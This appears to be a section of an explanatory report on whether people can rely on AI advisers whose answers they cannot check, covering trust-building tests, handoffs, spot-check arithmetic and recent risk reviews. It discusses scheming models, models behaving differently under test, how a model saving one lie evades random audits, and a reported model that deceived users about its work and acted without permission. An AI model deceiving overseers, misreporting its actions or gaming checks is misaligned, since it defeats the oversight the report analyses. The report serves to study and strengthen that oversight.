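Greenblatt proposes several ways to test a system on work that resembles tasks nobody can check. Developers could train a model on data from before a field made its main discoveries, then see whether it makes sensible progress, which experts today can judge. They could ask it to reproduce research that organisations have done but never published. They could also deliberately weaken the human oversight used in training and measure how much worse the model gets at harder tasks. If the quality of oversight makes little difference, there is more reason to expect good behaviour on tasks that nobody can oversee.

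He expects such tests to help developers make progress, but not to provide high assurance. Long trials are feasible because the systems work fast. Judging the results is the bottleneck, since on messy conceptual questions experts may need years to check work that would have taken people years to produce.

Greenblatt also mostly assumes that someone has separately dealt with scheming and anything else that would make the tests misleading, such as a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, though he says scheming is a large part of the difficulty. His conditions therefore help to decide whether an honest adviser is good enough to rely on, but they can't establish that an adviser is honest, because a competent schemer would try to pass every test he describes.

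### Can people train a better judge than themselves?

Joshua Clymer, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that people only need to build AI systems trustworthy enough to take over the job of working out how to keep vastly superhuman AI safe. Yudkowsky objected that people who can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones can't train a system to tell them apart either.

He illustrated this with Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. Suppose that in 2020 it wanted an AI that would honestly say whether the foundation's forecast of human-level AI in 2050 rested on social conformity. It could train the AI only on its own material. Whenever the foundation held an essay contest about its own mistakes, the judges gave the prize to someone who said the risk was even smaller than the foundation thought. An AI trained on those judgements would learn to reassure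 the judges.

Clymer replied that people could extend their trust in small steps. They might start with an AI that faithfully imitates what a top researcher would do in three months. Copies of it would build and check an imitation of six months' work, and so on. Seven doublings turn three months into 32 years. Because each system differs only slightly from the one that checks it, Clymer thought the main danger was that one would fake good behaviour. But every step has to work, and if each doubling had an independent 95% chance of preserving honesty, all seven would succeed about 70% of the time.

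Other participants doubted that the steps would work at all. One pointed out that many copies working for three months can't always replace one researcher thinking for six, because some work has to happen in sequence. Clymer agreed that his scheme was probably inefficient and said he had meant it as an illustration. He expected developers to instead train systems mostly on tasks with checkable answers, with a little human oversight at the end. Another participant replied that developers would then only be hoping that good performance on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones, which is the same gap that Lange's first condition exposes.

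Yudkowsky's objection is strong against training on human approval, since the system can learn the judges' weaknesses. It is less conclusive against training on mathematics or code, where a program can verify the answer and flattery doesn't help. Experiments such as Greenblatt's tests could partly answer whether skill and honesty learned there extend to questions of strategy.

The participants also disagreed about what to do after catching a model scheming. Training it not to show the signs may only teach it to hide them. One suggestion was to discard the model, train a new one differently and use the detector only to decide which models to keep. Suppose half of all newly trained models scheme, and the detector flags 80% of the schemers and 10% of the honest models. About 18% of the models it passes would be schemers, however many the developer had to discard first. If 95% of new models scheme,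 that share rises to about 81%. The approach therefore works only if the training methods often produce honest models. The 18% would also rise if the developer learned from each rejection how to get the next model past the detector.

### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI forecast *AI 2027*, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. Handing over trust means putting an AI in a position where it could do serious harm if it chose to, and relying on it not to. Handing over decisions means letting it decide in practice, even if a person formally approves. Both can happen while someone who relies on an AI adviser says that people still make every decision.

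A programmer who lets an AI write more code than she can inspect is trusting it not to hide a security hole there. If she also accepts all its design choices, she has handed over those decisions as well. Even if she can trust the AI not to hide a security hole, it doesn't follow that she should let it decide how to design the program. Kokotajlo compares this with a charity that hires an honest, obedient chief executive whose values differ from the board's, and then goes in a direction the board never intended.

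His example of someone who formally holds a decision but doesn't really make it is a child king with a grand vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. Similarly, a human signature changes little if the person signs whatever the AI recommends.

A reader of Kokotajlo's draft suggested a third kind, an "epistemic handoff", in which a president makes every decision personally but relies on an AI's briefings. Advisers bring about this kind of handoff. An asylum caseworker who reads only the AI's summary of an interview still decides the claim, but the summary determines what the caseworker knows about it.

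An organisation can measure how well human sign-off catches an AI's mistakes by planting wrong recommendations and counting how often people refuse to approve them. In the experiment on cognitive surrender, participants followed wrong advice 79.8% of the time. At that rate, people signing off an AI's decisions would stop about one wrong decision in five.

Another reader found the idea of handing over trust too vague to be useful. Employees could destroy most companies by acting together, yet nobody would say that the shareholders have made a "trust handoff". This reader preferred to ask how much oversight there is and whether power rests with one AI or many competing ones. Kokotajlo accepted part of the criticism, and the reader's questions have the advantage that their answers can be a matter of degree.

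### What trustworthy advisers could offer

The case for taking these risks is that reliable advisers could help with problems that people handle badly on their own. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber argues that they could help countries avoid a dangerous race to build superintelligence. He assumes that people trust their advisers, that the advisers deserve this trust because they use reliable methods to find the truth, and that those methods are similar enough for people to trust one another's advisers too.

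In one of his scenarios, everyone in the world has such an adviser. If an uncontrolled race is dangerous, the advisers tell their users. People also know that everyone else is hearing the same thing from an equally good source, which helps them act together more than a poll or petition would. In the other scenario, governments consult advisers about their rivals. Each government understands the likely results of its moves and knows that the others do too, which makes war through miscalculation less likely.

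Goldhaber insists that nobody should build an adviser to promote a particular policy, since that would destroy the trust his argument depends on. He also acknowledges that advisers might entrench what their users already believe, that companies might bias them against talk of catastrophic risk, and that people might not be able to tell whether the advice is wise.

If every government consults advisers that learned from the same text, the advisers may all make the same mistake, and each government will treat the others' agreement as confirmation. His argument therefore requires advisers whose agreement is good evidence that they are right, and the models tested so far have not met that requirement.

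### What control over advisers would require

People who rely on advisers without being able to check most answers would need at least the following to stay in control:

1. They can question several instances separately, and they record every answer before any instance sees another's.
2. The advisers are diverse in ways that make their errors and motives differ. Different brand names aren't enough, since nine models from seven families were worth only about two independent votes.
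3. Each adviser has done well in trials on questions with known answers that it could not have looked up.
4. Experts fully check a random sample of its real answers, which they choose after it has given them.
5. People can refuse an answer, or stop using the adviser altogether, without a loss they can't afford.

The last item is easy to lose without noticing. A ministry that replaces its country researchers with an AI adviser can still switch the adviser off, but it will have nobody left to answer the questions.

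Testing an adviser on questions with known answers can show a lot about how often it makes honest mistakes. If it answers n questions drawn at random from some category without a mistake, its users can be 95% confident that its error rate in that category is below about 3 ÷ n, which is 1% for 300 questions and 0.1% for 3,000. This limit doesn't apply to other categories of question, or to real use if the adviser can tell it apart from tests and behaves differently.

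Random checks of real answers avoid some of that problem. If experts check a share s of all answers and the adviser tells k lies, the chance of catching at least one is

P(at least one caught) = 1 − (1 − s)^k

When experts check 5% of answers, this gives:

| Number of lies | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 59 | 95% |

An adviser that lies twenty times has a 64% chance of being caught at least once, while one that saves a single lie for a decisive moment has a 19 in 20 chance of getting away with it. These figures assume that an expert who examines a lie always recognises it. If experts recognise only half the lies they examine, the chance of catching at least one of the twenty falls to 40%.

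An organisation can improve its chance of catching the most serious lies by checking important answers more often. Suppose it receives 10,000 answers and can check 500. It could check the 100 answers with the most at stake and choose the other 400 at random from the rest. Any lie among the 100 would then be checked. The chance of checking at least one of twenty lies among the ordinary answers would fall only from 64%, if all 500 were chosen at random, to 56%. This works if somebody can tell in advance which answers matter most, and if experts can determine whether those answers are correct.

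Sometimes nobody can check the advice, and people still have to act. It is then fair to compare the adviser with the best alternative, which may be a human expert's guess. If experts are right about 60% of the time on some kind of question, an adviser can be worth following without being infallible. But one expert's bad guess usually affects one place, while an adviser that a thousand hospitals consult could give all of them the same bad answer. A hospital group could limit the damage by trying the recommended treatment at one site first, which would also make the answer partly checkable. Relying on the adviser is much harder to defend when the first mistake would be irreversible.

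### How current models measure up

Developers have shown that they can refuse to use a model. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in ChatGPT the following month. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was more deceptive in tests, wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision the same day.

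The decision counts in OpenAI's favour, and it shows that honesty can get worse from one version to the next while ability improves. A good record with one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor, and each version needs its own trials. The kind of dishonesty OpenAI described is relatively easy to catch, because testers can compare a model's account of its actions with a log of them. They could not use a log to catch a misleading answer about the safety of a country or the next century.

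Outside reviewers have found weaker grounds for relying on AI models than the low current risk might suggest. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers, who work at METR, a group that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

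Models' limited abilities are a reason to worry less, but that reason weakens as models improve. It also applies less to advice than to catastrophes, because a model doesn't need exceptional abilities to mislead someone about a drug dose.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good test results less meaningful. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may well find real mistakes, but it is the Anthropic model being assessed, so its opinion is of little use to a reader who can't judge the assessment independently.

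Outsiders have had little access to the evidence, but they are getting more. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review, though it removed nothing. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, and it has no right to veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, "Anthropic gives six people from outside evaluator METR staff-like access, with no veto over publication of risk analysis").

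Evaluators may see evidence that the public can't. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Readers who want to know why have to rely on METR's judgment, much as a patient relies on a specialist's.
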